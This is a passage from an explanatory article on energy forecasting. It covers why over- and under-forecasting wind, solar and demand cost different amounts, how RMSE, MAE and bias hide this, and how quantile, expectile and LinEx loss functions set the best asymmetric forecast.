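# Unequal costs of over- and under-forecasting in energy operations, and how error metrics hide them

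## Energy forecasts and the decisions made on them

Energy forecasting means estimating how much electricity wind farms and solar panels will produce and how much customers will use, from minutes to several days ahead. Grid operators, energy traders and owners of backup power plants make commitments based on these estimates, then pay to correct the errors. A forecast that is too high rarely costs the same as one that is too low by the same amount. The usual accuracy scores don't account for this difference, so a forecaster can improve the score while increasing the cost of the errors.

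### Why supply has to match demand

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so power stations have to generate what customers use at the moment they use it. The frequency of the alternating current falls when generation is too low and rises when it is too high. In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) is responsible for keeping the frequency near 50 Hz, and NESO's *Balancing costs*, an introduction for the public, says that generation and use have to match "every second of every day".

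NESO nearly always keeps the grid's frequency close to 50 Hz. Its *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report Reported Metrics Annex* (2026) lists one occasion in the year to March 2026 when the frequency strayed by 0.3 to 0.5 Hz for more than a minute, and none when it strayed further. The forecasts NESO relied on were often wrong by hundreds of megawatts, but these errors added to customers' bills without causing blackouts.

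Many power stations need hours to start, so an operator must decide in advance when to start them. It needs forecasts of wind and solar output, of demand, and of net demand, which is demand minus wind and solar output. Gas, nuclear and hydro stations, batteries and imports together have to supply the net demand.

*Forecasting Wind and Solar Generation*, a guide from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), describes two types of forecasting method. Physical methods adapt a numerical weather prediction to the terrain around a site and convert the result into energy output. Statistical methods correct that result with past and live generation data. The simplest statistical method, persistence, assumes that output will stay at its current level, and forecasters often use it as a benchmark for more complex methods.

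Demand forecasts used to depend mostly on habits and temperature, but solar power has changed that. Rooftop panels and small solar farms feed local networks, so their output registers with NESO as a fall in demand on the national network. Errors in forecasting sunshine are now the largest source of error in NESO's demand forecasts. Over three days in March 2026, Britain's solar output peaked at 10.8 GW, then 4.1 GW, then 9.5 GW. On the middle day, the day-ahead demand forecast was wrong by 5.5 GW in one half-hour, in a month when demand never rose above 38.2 GW.

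### From forecast to settlement

Forecasts, schedules and payments follow much the same order in most power systems, starting with the forecast. *Grid Integration Series* (Gutierrez, Monteforte and colleagues, 2020), a guide for countries new to wind and solar power, gives the example of an operator that wants the forecast for the whole of tomorrow by 10 a.m. today. If the forecast comes in quarter-hour blocks, it contains 96 numbers. The first applies 14 hours after the deadline and the last nearly 38 hours after it, by which time the weather may differ from what was forecast.

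Next, the operator and the market fix a day-ahead schedule, the commitment to produce, buy or sell on the following day. The operator draws it up by combining the forecasts with each generator's available capacity, costs and minimum output. The schedule covers generation, exchanges with neighbouring grids, purchases, sales and reserve, which is capacity kept ready to raise or lower supply at short notice.

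Forecasters can usually revise their forecasts after that. When Gutierrez and colleagues wrote, most markets allowed hourly revisions, while Indian rules allowed one revision for each block, made at least an hour ahead. Later forecasts are generally better, but as NREL points out, a new forecast helps only if it arrives while the operator can still change a decision. If the operator learns of a shortage three hours ahead, a gas plant that takes six hours to start won't be ready in time.

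The operator must then close any gap between the schedule and the outturn, which is the output or demand that actually occurs. It does this by telling some plants to generate more or less, or by drawing on reserve. Afterwards, in settlement, each company pays or is paid the imbalance price for its own deviation. By the time the operator acts, the cheap ways to close the gap are often no longer available, and the remaining options for a shortage differ from those for a surplus. Much of the difference in cost between over- and under-forecasting comes from this.

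The decisions that people make along the way fall under three headings: dispatch, trading and backup planning.

Dispatch is the choice of which power stations run, and at what level. Large conventional stations typically need their instructions a day ahead, so a day-ahead forecast that overstates the wind leaves too few of them running, and the operator has to call on faster, more expensive stations. A forecast that understates the wind leaves too many running. The operator can turn them down, but only to their minimum output. If there is still too much power, it has to use curtailment, which means holding wind or solar output below what the weather allows. Starting and stopping thermal stations needlessly also adds costs.

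Over- and under-forecasting can also cost traders different amounts of money. Suppose a wind farm sells 100 MWh in the day-ahead market for a given hour, based on its forecast. If it produces 80 MWh, it has to pay the imbalance price for the missing 20. If it produces 120 MWh, it receives the imbalance price for the extra 20, which may be well below the day-ahead price. The relative cost of the two errors depends on each market's settlement rules.

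Backup planners decide how much spare capacity to hold in case the forecast is wrong. Some early planners considered holding a megawatt of reserve for every megawatt of wind and solar on the grid. Forecasting made that unnecessary, according to Gutierrez and colleagues, and the Texas grid operator cut its reserve requirement with measures that included shorter forecast lead times and dispatch every 5 minutes instead of every 15. Planners still have to choose how rare a shortage to prepare for. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026), a paper on demand forecasts for safety-critical systems, proposes measuring the extra upward capacity needed to cover 99.5% of under-forecast errors. A factory owner with a battery or diesel generator makes the same choice on a smaller scale, and too much backup means paying for equipment that sits idle.

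Scheduling too little generation can lead to load shedding, in which the operator deliberately cuts off some customers because supply is short. Economists price this using the value of lost load, the estimated cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they wanted but did not get.

### Short and long

Forecast error is the forecast minus the outturn:

e = f − a

where f is the forecast and a is the actual value. A positive error is an over-forecast and a negative error an under-forecast. (Some authors subtract the other way round, which reverses every sign.) Unless demand is named, the two words refer to output.

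Operators and traders also use the words "short" and "long", which describe the result of a forecast error. A system or a company is short when it has less power than it scheduled or needs, and long when it has more. NESO's *Daily Balancing Costs* (2025) for 27 November 2025, for example, records that the market "alternated between long and short throughout the day". Which word applies depends on what was forecast as well as the sign of the error, because over-forecasting wind leaves a system short, whereas over-forecasting demand leaves it long.

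| Forecast | Sign of error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output too high | Positive | Short |
| Output too low | Negative | Long |
| Demand too high | Positive | Long |
| Demand too low | Negative | Short |

Suppose that an operator expects demand of 30 GW and wind output of 8 GW, and schedules 22 GW from other plant. If the wind delivers only 7 GW, the operator needs 23 GW from the other plant and is 1 GW short. If the wind delivers its 8 GW but demand reaches 31 GW, the operator again needs 23 GW and is again 1 GW short. The control room has the same problem either way and the same means of solving it. In general:

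shortfall = error in output − error in demand

Errors can also cancel in the subtraction. If wind and demand both come in 1 GW below forecast, the 22 GW schedule is still exactly right.

### What an error costs

The cost-of-error function gives the extra operating cost, relative to a perfect forecast, of an error of a given sign and size. A perfect forecast therefore has zero cost of error, even though generating the power still costs money.

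*Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting* (2021) lists sub-optimal dispatch, expensive balancing power and load shedding among the costs of under-forecasting demand. For over-forecasting, *Reliable Grid Forecasting* lists wasted fuel and curtailment, and adds that a surplus rarely threatens system stability. These costs have little in common, so there is no particular reason to expect them to be equal.

*Application-Driven Learning* (2021), a paper on forecasting demand and setting reserves together, gives a small example of how to work out the cost of a forecast error. A single power station generates at $10 per MWh, and every megawatt-hour it fails to deliver costs $100. If the operator schedules 1 MWh and demand is 2 MWh, the total cost is $10 for generation plus $100 for the shortfall, or $110. With a perfect forecast, the operator would have generated 2 MWh for $20, so the error cost $90. Over-forecasting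 by the same 1 MWh would have wasted $10 of generation, one ninth as much.

Real cost functions can be more complicated. Costs often rise faster than the error because operators use the cheapest remedies first. *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics* (2022), which draws on a battery-scheduling competition, argues that quadratic functions, in which doubling the error quadruples the cost, can describe some energy systems well. In that competition, under-forecasting demand appeared to have a marked asymmetric effect on the final cost.

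For most purposes a pair of constant prices is enough to show what is going on. Let an over-forecast of output cost 50 per MWh and an under-forecast cost 10 per MWh:

C(e) = 50e if e is positive, and 10 × |e| if e is negative

The wind farm sold 100 MWh but produced 80, so it over-forecast by 20 MWh, which costs 1,000 at these prices. If it had produced 120 MWh, the error would have been the same size but cost 200. The prices are invented and have no currency. Shortfalls cost more in this example because that is the more familiar case, but the real ratio between the two costs varies from hour to hour and can reverse.

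Reversal is most likely when demand is low, the wind is strong and conventional stations are already at minimum output. A shortage is then easy to fix because plenty of running plant can generate more, but a surplus is hard to remove because those stations cannot reduce output further without shutting down. In Britain in March 2026, day-ahead power averaged £98.28 per MWh. NESO paid an average of £144.94 per MWh for extra output, about £47 more than the day-ahead price, and £7.99 per MWh for reductions. A surplus megawatt-hour bought at the day-ahead price would therefore have cost about £106: £98 to buy it and £8 to have output reduced. These averages show that a surplus can cost more than a shortage, but they are a poor guide to the price of a forecast error, because most of the reductions that month dealt with full power lines rather than bad forecasts.

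Forecast errors don't explain all of Britain's balancing costs, which NESO put at £3,093 million for the year to March 2026. When the lines out of Scotland are full, NESO pays generators behind the bottleneck to turn down and others beyond it to turn up, and it would have to do so even if every forecast were perfect. *Grid lock* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) cites a NESO figure of £2.0 billion for such payments in 2025–26, about two-thirds of the total. The share was similar a year earlier, at £1.7 billion out of £2.7 billion, according to pv magazine.

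The most expensive day of the financial year was 12 March 2026, at about £24.8 million, when strong winds coincided with numerous transmission outages in Scotland. It was not among the month's three worst days for either the wind or the demand forecast. The worst day for the wind forecast was 5 March, and 6 March was one of the three worst for demand, but each cost less than £10 million, below the month's average of £12 million a day.

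It is harder to say how much of the remaining third comes from forecast error. NESO divides its daily costs under headings such as energy imbalance, reserve, frequency control and constraints, and none of them isolates the cost of forecast error. Reserve, for instance, also covers power station breakdowns.

### The usual measures of accuracy

Forecasters seldom know the cost-of-error function of the people who use their forecasts, and they generally report statistical measures instead. Three are common. For n forecasts with errors e₁ to eₙ:

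- Root mean square error (RMSE) = √[(e₁² + … + eₙ²) / n], which gives large errors extra weight.
- Mean absolute error (MAE) = (|e₁| + … + |eₙ|) / n, the average size of the errors.
- Bias = (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n, the average error with its sign.

RMSE and MAE discard the sign of each error, while bias keeps it but lets positive and negative errors cancel. NESO reports the accuracy of its day-ahead forecasts as absolute error. In 2025–26 its demand forecast missed by an average of 682 MW, against a five-year average of 628 MW, and its wind forecast missed by 4.58% of capacity, against 4.71%. These figures have no sign, so they don't show how often the forecasts left Britain short or long.

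## What RMSE, MAE and bias record and what they leave out

A year of hourly forecasts produces 8,760 errors, which an accuracy score reduces to a single number. Someone with the full list could work out the average cost directly, by putting each error through the cost-of-error function C and taking the mean:

average cost = [C(e₁) + … + C(eₙ)] / n

Before the event there is no list, only some idea of which errors are likely. If p(e) is the probability density of an error e, the expected cost is

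E[C] = ∫ C(e) p(e) de

A forecast's expected cost is the sum of the costs of all possible errors, each weighted by its probability. It depends on the whole distribution of errors, whereas RMSE, MAE and bias each summarise one feature of that distribution.

### When RMSE is enough

If a forecast error e has cost C(e) = k × e², with the same k at all times, the expected cost is k × RMSE², so a lower RMSE always means a lower expected cost.

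RMSE determines the cost of forecast errors only if cost rises with the square of the error and is the same in both directions. Suppose one forecast is 10 MW too high for an hour and exactly right for the next three. The average squared error is 100 / 4 = 25, so the RMSE is 5 MW. A second forecast that is 5 MW too high in all four hours also has an RMSE of 5 MW. If RMSE determined cost, the two forecasts would cost the same, so one 10 MW error would have to cost as much as four 5 MW errors. Repeating the argument with other numbers of perfect hours shows that cost would have to rise with the square of the error at every size. It would also have to be the same in both directions, because a constant error of −5 MW has the same RMSE as a constant error of +5 MW. At the example price of 50 per MWh for over-forecasts, however, the first forecast costs 500 and the second costs 1,000.

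When forecasters choose squared error, it is seldom because it matches anyone's costs. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, warned that the cost functions people use in practice may be quite different from the squared cost that theory often assumes. Diebold and Shin (2016), in *Assessing Point Forecast Accuracy by Stochastic Error Distance*, attributed the popularity of squared error mainly to mathematical convenience.

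Pricing an error one megawatt at a time shows what squared error assumes. Expected cost is the cost of each additional megawatt of error multiplied by the probability that the error is at least that large, summed over all sizes and both directions. Under squared error, the hundredth megawatt costs about ten times as much as the tenth. Some increase is plausible, but it would be a coincidence if the cost of each additional megawatt rose in a straight line from zero, and at the same rate for shortages as for surpluses.

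### Bias and scatter

RMSE combines two kinds of error that have different remedies. Write b for the bias and split each error into the bias and a remainder, eᵢ = b + dᵢ. Squaring gives

eᵢ² = b² + 2b × dᵢ + dᵢ²

The remainders average to zero, because b is the mean of the errors, so the middle term disappears when we average over all n errors. The last term becomes the variance of the errors, which measures how widely they scatter around their own mean. So

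RMSE² = bias² + variance

A forecaster can remove a steady bias by subtracting it from every forecast, but reducing the scatter takes better data or a better model. Hodson, Over and Foks (2021), in *Mean squared error, deconstructed*, recommend routinely splitting squared error into components. They did this for three models of river flow at 1,021 gauging stations in the United States, with components for season and variability, among others.

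RMSE depends on the square of the bias, so the sign of the bias is lost. Errors of +14 and −2 MW have a bias of 6 and a variance of 64, which gives an RMSE of √(36 + 64) = 10. Errors of −14 and +2 MW have a bias of −6 and the same RMSE. At the example prices of 50 for over-forecasts and 10 for under-forecasts, the first pair costs 720 and the second 240.

### The direction of the errors

The effect is greatest when all the errors are in the same direction. A forecast that is always 10 MW too high and one that is always 10 MW too low both have an RMSE and MAE of 10 MW, but the first costs 500 an hour and the second 100.

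The bias, +10 in one case and −10 in the other, supplies the missing information. In fact, if the two prices are constant, MAE and bias together give the cost exactly. Let O be the average over-forecast, counting hours without one as zero, and let U be the average size of the under-forecasts, counted the same way. Then

MAE = O + U

bias = O − U

Adding and subtracting these gives O = (MAE + bias) / 2 and U = (MAE − bias) / 2, so

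average cost = over-price × (MAE + bias) / 2 + under-price × (MAE − bias) / 2

With prices of 50 and 10, this simplifies to 30 × MAE + 20 × bias. The forecast that is always too high costs 300 + 200 = 500 an hour, and the one that is always too low costs 300 − 200 = 100. RMSE isn't needed to calculate the cost. *An Initial Study on Load Forecasting Considering Economic Factors* (2017) proposed fitting demand models to a cost of this kind, with one price for the total under-forecast and another for the total over-forecast.

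Without the bias, the average error gives only a range for the cost. At the example prices, NESO's average demand error of 682 MW in 2025–26 would cost 34,100 an hour if every error left Britain short and 6,820 an hour if every error left it long.

Over- and under-forecasts cancel out in bias, so it can be near zero even when the errors are large. *Evaluation Metrics for Wind Power Forecasts* (2022), a review of 116 papers, objects to bias for this reason, but the objection doesn't justify omitting bias from a paper that also reports MAE, which would show the large errors.

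### A few large errors

The identity fails when the price depends on the size of the error. Suppose an operator holds 20 MW of reserve and has to shed load, at a cost of 5,000 per MWh shed, when a shortfall exceeds that reserve. One wind forecast is 30 MW too high for an hour and 10 MW too low for the next three hours. Another has the same errors with the signs reversed.

| Hourly errors (MW) | RMSE | MAE | Bias | Cost at constant prices | Cost with load shedding |
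|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30, −10, −10, −10 | 17.3 | 15 | 0 | 1,800 | 51,300 |
| −30, +10, +10, +10 | 17.3 | 15 | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

In the first case, the reserve covers 20 MW of the shortfall for 1,000, the last 10 MW costs 50,000, and the three surpluses cost 300. In the second case, no shortfall is larger than 10 MW, so the operator sheds no load. RMSE, MAE and bias are the same for both forecasts, but the first costs more than 28 times as much as the second.

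One response is to report another feature of the error distribution. *On the usefulness of solar energy forecasting* (2016) models an asymmetric cost function as squared error plus a linear term and a cubic term. The average cost then depends on RMSE, bias and the mean cubed error. The mean cubed error is +6,000 for the first forecast in the table and −6,000 for the second, so it distinguishes them. But a cubic curve is a poor match for a price that jumps from 50 to 5,000 at a particular size of shortfall. For such a price, the user needs to know how often the shortfall exceeds the reserve, and by how much.

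Large errors are fairly common in wind forecasting. One way to gauge this is to divide RMSE by MAE. The ratio is 1 if all errors are the same size, and rises as more of the total error falls in a few bad hours. For normally distributed errors, it is at most about 1.25. *Evaluation Metrics for Wind Power Forecasts* found an average ratio of 1.35.

The review also compared a study's best method with a simpler one in 33 cases, and the best method had the higher ratio in 77% of them. So better methods tend to reduce typical errors more than occasional large ones. If most of the cost comes from the large errors, it may fall proportionally less than MAE does. But the ratio doesn't show whether the large errors were over- or under-forecasts, since it is 1.15 for both forecasts in the table.

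### When the errors happen

Even the full distribution of errors may not be enough to determine their total cost, because the cost of an error changes with the state of the grid. Suppose a shortfall costs 50 per MWh in an ordinary hour and 1,000 in an hour when spare capacity is scarce, while a surplus costs 10 in both. A wind forecast is 10 MW too high in one of these hours and 10 MW too low in the other. If the over-forecast comes in the ordinary hour, the total cost is 500 + 100 = 600. If it comes in the scarce hour, the total is 10,000 + 100 = 10,100.

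The order of the errors makes no difference to RMSE, MAE or bias, or to a histogram of the errors. Using an average price doesn't help either. The average shortfall price is 525, which gives a total of 5,350 in both cases, too high by 4,750 in one and too low by 4,750 in the other. To get the right answer, one has to work out the expected cost in each situation s separately and then average over the situations:

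E[C] = Σ P(s) × ∫ C(e, s) p(e | s) de

P(s) is the probability of situation s, C(e, s) is the cost of error e in that situation, and p(e | s) is the distribution of errors given that situation.

*Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting* provides some evidence that prices vary in this way. It simulated 10,000 demand forecasts, spread evenly within 10% of the true demand, on a small test grid with six generators and three batteries. It then fitted one cost curve to all 24 hours. For under-forecasts, the curve overestimated the cost at hour 8 and underestimated it at hour 19, so the same percentage error cost more in the evening. In the morning the generators were running steadily and the batteries still held plenty of energy. From hour 15 demand climbed and less flexible capacity was left to correct a mistake.

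In *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems*, Xu and Teng (2026) argue that the relation between forecast errors and operating costs depends too much on context for any simple formula to capture. They note that operators in California sometimes adjust a demand forecast deliberately, for example to have more plants available that can change their output quickly. If the original forecast turns out to be right, the adjustment counts as an error in RMSE, even though the operator made it to keep the grid manageable.

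A forecast can have a small average error and still be no use for the decision at hand. IEA Wind (2021), an international research programme, gives the example of a midday solar forecast made up to four hours ahead. Its MAE was 4% of capacity, 15% better than "smart persistence", a benchmark that assumes cloud conditions stay the same while the sun moves. But the operator had to decide how much reserve to hold at midday, which depended on how much solar output would vary, and the forecast had no skill at predicting high variability.

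Training on squared error can make this problem worse. *Potential root mean square error skill score* (Mayer and Yang, 2024) explains that forecasts optimised for squared error vary less than the outturns and lack extreme values. If a forecaster doesn't know whether a cloud will arrive at noon or at one o'clock, the forecast with the lowest expected RMSE is a moderate dip across both hours, even though the real dip will be short and deep.

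### The case for RMSE

RMSE nevertheless remains a standard measure. In the 116 wind papers, the most common metrics were RMSE, MAE and the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the outturn. Eckhoff, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Electrical Load Forecasting in the Industrial Sector*, found that research on demand relies heavily on the same three, and called for metrics that take account of system economics. *Networked Spatial Effects in European Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) calls MAE and RMSE the two most popular measures for single-number forecasts. *SolarBench* (2026), a benchmark for very short-term solar forecasts, uses RMSE as a main metric and lists MAE and bias as additional ones. Grid authorities use RMSE too. *An improved wind power prediction via a novel wind ramp identification algorithm* (2025) takes its indicators, including RMSE and MAE, from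 the requirements of the dispatch system in China's Jiangxi province.

Forecasters use RMSE partly for practical reasons. *NFISiS* (2025), a paper on renewable energy forecasting, mentions that RMSE is sensitive to outliers, suits optimisation and allows comparison between models. Sensitivity to outliers is useful when large errors are disproportionately expensive. An error of 20 MW in one hour followed by three perfect hours has the same MAE as four hourly errors of 5 MW, but twice the RMSE. *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (2026) uses RMSE as its main accuracy metric and points to its sensitivity to unusual days, such as extreme cold snaps. However, a few faulty meter readings can dominate the score.

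RMSE also requires no assumptions about prices, which is useful because one forecast may serve many users with different needs. Mayer and Yang give the example of China, where regional grids penalise solar forecast errors under four different schemes. A forecaster who minimised the cost under one scheme could do badly under another. Prices also change, so a monetary score from ten years ago might depend more on the market at the time than on the quality of the forecast.

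Comparing forecasts across sites is easier with RMSE than with costs, but not with raw RMSE. An error of 50 MW is serious for a 100 MW wind farm and minor for a national fleet. Dividing by capacity corrects for size, but some sites also have more changeable weather. Forecasters therefore often use a skill score, which measures the improvement over a simple benchmark:

skill = 1 − RMSE of the forecast / RMSE of the benchmark

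If the benchmark has an RMSE of 10 MW and the forecast 8 MW, the skill is 20%. Mayer and Yang say that this is the most widely used score in solar forecasting, and that skill scores allow comparisons between places and periods if users keep the scores' limits in mind.

There is a more fundamental argument for RMSE when the user wants a forecast of the mean. Suppose the outturn for a given hour is uncertain and the forecaster has to choose a single number f. By the same algebra as before, the expected squared error is

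(f − mean outturn)² + variance of the outturn

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals the mean. Mean forecasts are useful to a grid operator because the forecasts for a hundred wind farms sum to the mean forecast for all of them, however closely their outputs are related. Quantiles, which minimise the cost when over- and under-forecasting have different constant prices per unit, don't generally add up in this way.

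RMSE can rank forecasts correctly even when costs are asymmetric. Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, their errors are normally distributed, and the cost function doesn't change over time. Their error distributions then differ only in width. The forecast with the wider distribution has larger errors in both directions, so it costs more under any cost function that rises with the size of the error. At the example prices, an RMSE of 10 MW corresponds to an MAE of about 8 MW and a cost of about 239 an hour, while an RMSE of 8 MW corresponds to a cost of about 191 an hour. Diebold and Shin show that RMSE and MAE always rank such forecasts in the same order, but can disagree if a forecast is biased. They expect more disagreement where errors are skewed or extreme errors are common.

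RMSE and similar measures seem to identify large improvements in a forecast reasonably well, but small ones poorly. In *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting*, replacing a linear regression with a neural network cut the average percentage error from 5.77% to 5.36%. It also cut the extra cost caused by forecast errors from 24.0% to 22.3% of the cost with perfect forecasts. Training the network on simulated hourly costs instead of squared error then raised the average error slightly, to 5.49%, but cut the extra cost to 19.2%.

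Other studies find that the most accurate forecast doesn't always lead to the lowest operating costs. *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (2025) compared two ways of combining several forecasts to decide which power stations to start. Weighting the forecasts by past accuracy gave an RMSE of 0.379, while weighting them by their effect on operating costs gave 0.382 but saved $33,164. In *Deriving Loss Function for Value-oriented Renewable Energy Forecasting* (2023), a model trained on operating costs predicted less wind power than one trained for accuracy, because shortages cost more than surpluses. The savings grew with the amount of wind on the system.

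The evidence from trading is mixed. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) compared the accuracy of day-ahead price forecasts with the profits from trading on them. On data from the European exchange EPEX, improvements in accuracy did not appear to correlate with improvements in profit per trade. The link was clearer in the Iberian and New England markets, but even there only the methods with the best RMSE outperformed the benchmark financially.

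## The best single forecast when the two errors cost different amounts

If a wind farm expects to produce 100 MW in a given hour, and each megawatt-hour of shortfall costs more than each megawatt-hour of surplus, it saves money on average by promising less than 100 MW. How much less it should promise depends on the ratio between the two costs and on how uncertain the output is.

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must decide each morning how many copies to stock, knowing that unsold copies will be worthless by evening and that running out means losing sales. The idea goes back at least to 1888, when Edgeworth worked out in *The mathematical theory of banking* how much cash a bank should hold to meet random withdrawals.

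### The newsvendor rule

Let f be the amount the farm commits to for the hour and y the outturn. Each MWh of over-forecast costs a, and each MWh of under-forecast costs b. The farm has a predictive distribution for y, in which F(f) is the probability that y will be f or less.

Suppose the farm considers committing one more megawatt-hour.

- With probability F(f), the outturn is below f. The extra megawatt-hour adds to the shortfall and costs a.
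- With probability 1 − F(f), the outturn is above f. The extra megawatt-hour reduces the surplus and saves b.

The expected change in cost is therefore

a × F(f) − b × [1 − F(f)]

When f is low, a shortfall is unlikely, so this is negative and the farm should commit more. As f rises, so does F(f), and eventually the next megawatt-hour costs as much as it saves. At that point a × F(f) = b × [1 − F(f)], which rearranges to

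F(f) = b / (a + b)

The cheapest commitment is the quantile at b / (a + b). At the example prices of 50 and 10, that is 10/60, or 1/6, so the farm should commit to a level that the outturn has a one-in-six chance of falling below. Only the ratio of the prices matters, so prices of 500 and 100 would give the same answer. Equal prices give the median, and swapping them in the example gives the 5/6 quantile.

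Suppose the predictive distribution is normal with a mean of 100 MW and a standard deviation of 20 MW. Its 1/6 quantile is 0.967 standard deviations below the mean, so the farm should commit 100 − 0.967 × 20 = 80.7 MW.

*Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) gives formulas for the expected cost. With a standard deviation of σ, committing the mean costs (a + b) × σ × 0.399, where 0.399 is the height of the standard normal curve at its centre. The formula for committing the best quantile replaces 0.399 with the curve's height at that quantile, which here is 0.250. The expected cost is therefore 60 × 20 × 0.399 = 479 an hour at 100 MW and 60 × 20 × 0.250 = 300 an hour at 80.7 MW.

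| Commitment (MW) | Chance of a shortfall | Expected cost per hour | RMSE (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 479 | 20.0 |
| 90 | 31% | 337 | 22.4 |
| 80.7 | 17% | 300 | 27.8 |
| 70 | 7% | 335 | 36.1 |
| 60 | 2% | 410 | 44.7 |

Cutting the commitment from 100 MW to 80.7 MW reduces the average shortfall from 8 MWh to 1.8 MWh and raises the average surplus from 8 MWh to 21.1 MWh. The expected cost falls by 37% because a MWh of shortfall costs much more than a MWh of surplus. RMSE rises by 39% because the forecast now has a bias of −19.3 MW.

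The cost changes little near the minimum, so the farm's operator doesn't need exact prices. If the operator assumed shortfalls cost three times as much as surpluses, when they actually cost five times as much, the farm would commit 86.5 MW and pay 314 an hour, only 5% more than the minimum.

The same rule applies to demand, although there under-forecasting is usually the more expensive error. In the example from *Application-Driven Learning*, under-forecasting demand by 1 MWh cost $90 and over-forecasting it cost $10. The quantile is 90/100, so the operator should schedule enough to cover demand nine times out of ten.

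### Mean, median, quantile and expectile

The best single forecast depends on the loss function. The effect is easier to see with a lopsided distribution than with a normal one, whose mean and median are the same. Suppose a wind farm's output in a given hour is equally likely to be 20, 50, 55, 60 or 140 MWh.

| Loss function | Best forecast | Value (MWh) | Expected cost at prices of 50 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
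| Squared error | Mean | 65 | 900 |
| Absolute error | Median | 55 | 580 |
| Squared error, with weights of 50 for over-forecasts and 10 for under-forecasts | Expectile | 45 | 500 |
| Absolute error, with the same weights | 1/6 quantile | 20 | 450 |

The expectile is the least familiar of these. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) credits it to Newey and Powell, who introduced it in 1987. It is the value at which the total weighted distance to the outturns below equals the total weighted distance to the outturns above. Here it is 45 MWh. The one outturn below is 25 MWh away, which gives 50 × 25 = 1,250. The four outturns above are 5, 10, 15 and 95 MWh away, a total of 125 MWh, which gives 10 × 125 = 1,250.

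A quantile depends on how many outturns lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. If the highest outturn were 1,000 MWh instead of 140, the median and the 1/6 quantile would stay the same, but the mean and the expectile would rise. In the normal example, the expectile with these weights is 87.3 MW, between the mean of 100 and the quantile of 80.7.

The forecast that minimises mean absolute percentage error is different again, because the same miss counts for more when output is low. In the example, it is 50 MWh. Gneiting warns that this measure tends to favour severe under-forecasts, which a business may not have intended.

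If a client asks for the "best" forecast without saying what it is for, one competent forecaster could therefore answer 65 and another 20. Gneiting argues that the client should either tell forecasters the loss function in advance or ask for a particular quantity, such as the mean or a given quantile.

### Other cost curves

Christoffersen and Diebold call the constant-price loss function "linlin", because it is linear on both sides of zero:

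C(e) = a × e if e is positive, and b × |e| otherwise

Pinball loss is LinLin loss divided by a + b. With q = b / (a + b), the loss is (1 − q) × e for an over-forecast and q × |e| for an under-forecast. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the best forecast, so it is still the quantile at q. LinLin suits a user for whom each extra megawatt-hour of error in a given direction costs the same.

Asymmetric squared loss replaces the straight lines with parabolas:

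C(e) = a × e² if e is positive, and b × e² otherwise

The best forecast is the expectile when each extra megawatt-hour of error costs more than the one before, as happens when an operator uses its cheapest remedies first.

LinEx loss combines a line with an exponential curve. Hal Varian introduced it in 1975 for assessing property values. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, writes it as

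C(e) = k × [exp(αe) − αe − 1]

where k sets the scale and α the asymmetry. If α is positive, the cost rises almost exponentially for over-forecasts and almost linearly for under-forecasts. The ratio between them depends on the size of the error. With α at 0.05 per MW, a 20 MW over-forecast costs about twice as much as a 20 MW under-forecast, but a 100 MW over-forecast costs 36 times as much as a 100 MW under-forecast. For very small errors, the curve is close to ordinary squared error. LinEx therefore suits a user who can absorb small errors in either direction but for whom a large shortage would be disastrous.

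To find the best forecast, set the derivative of the expected cost to zero. This gives exp(αf) × E[exp(−αy)] = 1, and for a normal distribution the solution is

f = mean − α × variance / 2

In the example, the best forecast is 100 − 0.05 × 400 / 2 = 90 MW. The margin below the mean is proportional to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the margin. Under LinLin or asymmetric squared loss, it only doubles the margin. A user who chooses the wrong loss curve may therefore have a suitable margin on a typical day but a poor one on a very uncertain day.

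Khabibrakhmanov and colleagues took another approach in *On the usefulness of solar energy forecasting*. They treated the asymmetry as a small perturbation of squared error and asked how to correct an existing forecast to allow for it. Suppose the cost is

C(e) = e² + 0.01 × e³

An error of +20 MW then costs 480 and one of −20 MW costs 320. Take an unbiased forecast whose errors are symmetric with a standard deviation of 20 MW, and lower it by m megawatts. The expected cost becomes

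400 + m² − 12m − 0.01 × m³

If the asymmetry is small, the last term hardly matters. The best correction is 6 MW without it, which reduces the cost from 400 to 364, and 6.7 MW with it, which reduces the cost to 361. This approach is useful because it gives an explicit formula for how much a user can gain from knowing the asymmetry. Khabibrakhmanov and colleagues applied it to solar forecasts from several weather models at a site in Rutland, Vermont. It works only for mild asymmetry. On the curve above, the cost of an under-forecast starts to fall once the error passes 67 MW, which makes no sense for a real system.

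Fatemi's (2017) dissertation, *Application of Signal Processing Methods in Energy and Water Sustainability Optimization*, which covers solar forecasting, uses a piecewise linear curve to represent costs that jump. In one version, over-forecasts cost 60 per unit up to an error of 0.15 units and 10,000 per unit beyond that.

Granger showed in 1999 that the best forecast for any cost curve of this kind is the one at which the curve's expected slope is zero. The operator in the earlier example holds 20 MW of reserve and pays 5,000 per MWh for any load it sheds beyond that. With the same normal distribution as before, its best commitment falls from 80.7 MW to about 61 MW. Committing 80.7 MW would now cost about 1,216 an hour, compared with 447 at the new optimum.

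Someone has to supply the parameters for whichever curve a forecaster chooses. *Real Estate Price Prediction* elicited them for LinLin, asymmetric squared and LinEx losses, then compared the valuations each loss produced for two properties. In *Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions*, Dress, Lessmann and von Mettenheim (2017) used the same three losses to predict the resale prices of leased cars. They acknowledge that the curves only approximate real costs. For instance, all three curves rise without limit, but the loss on a car lease is limited.

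### Fixed and varying margins

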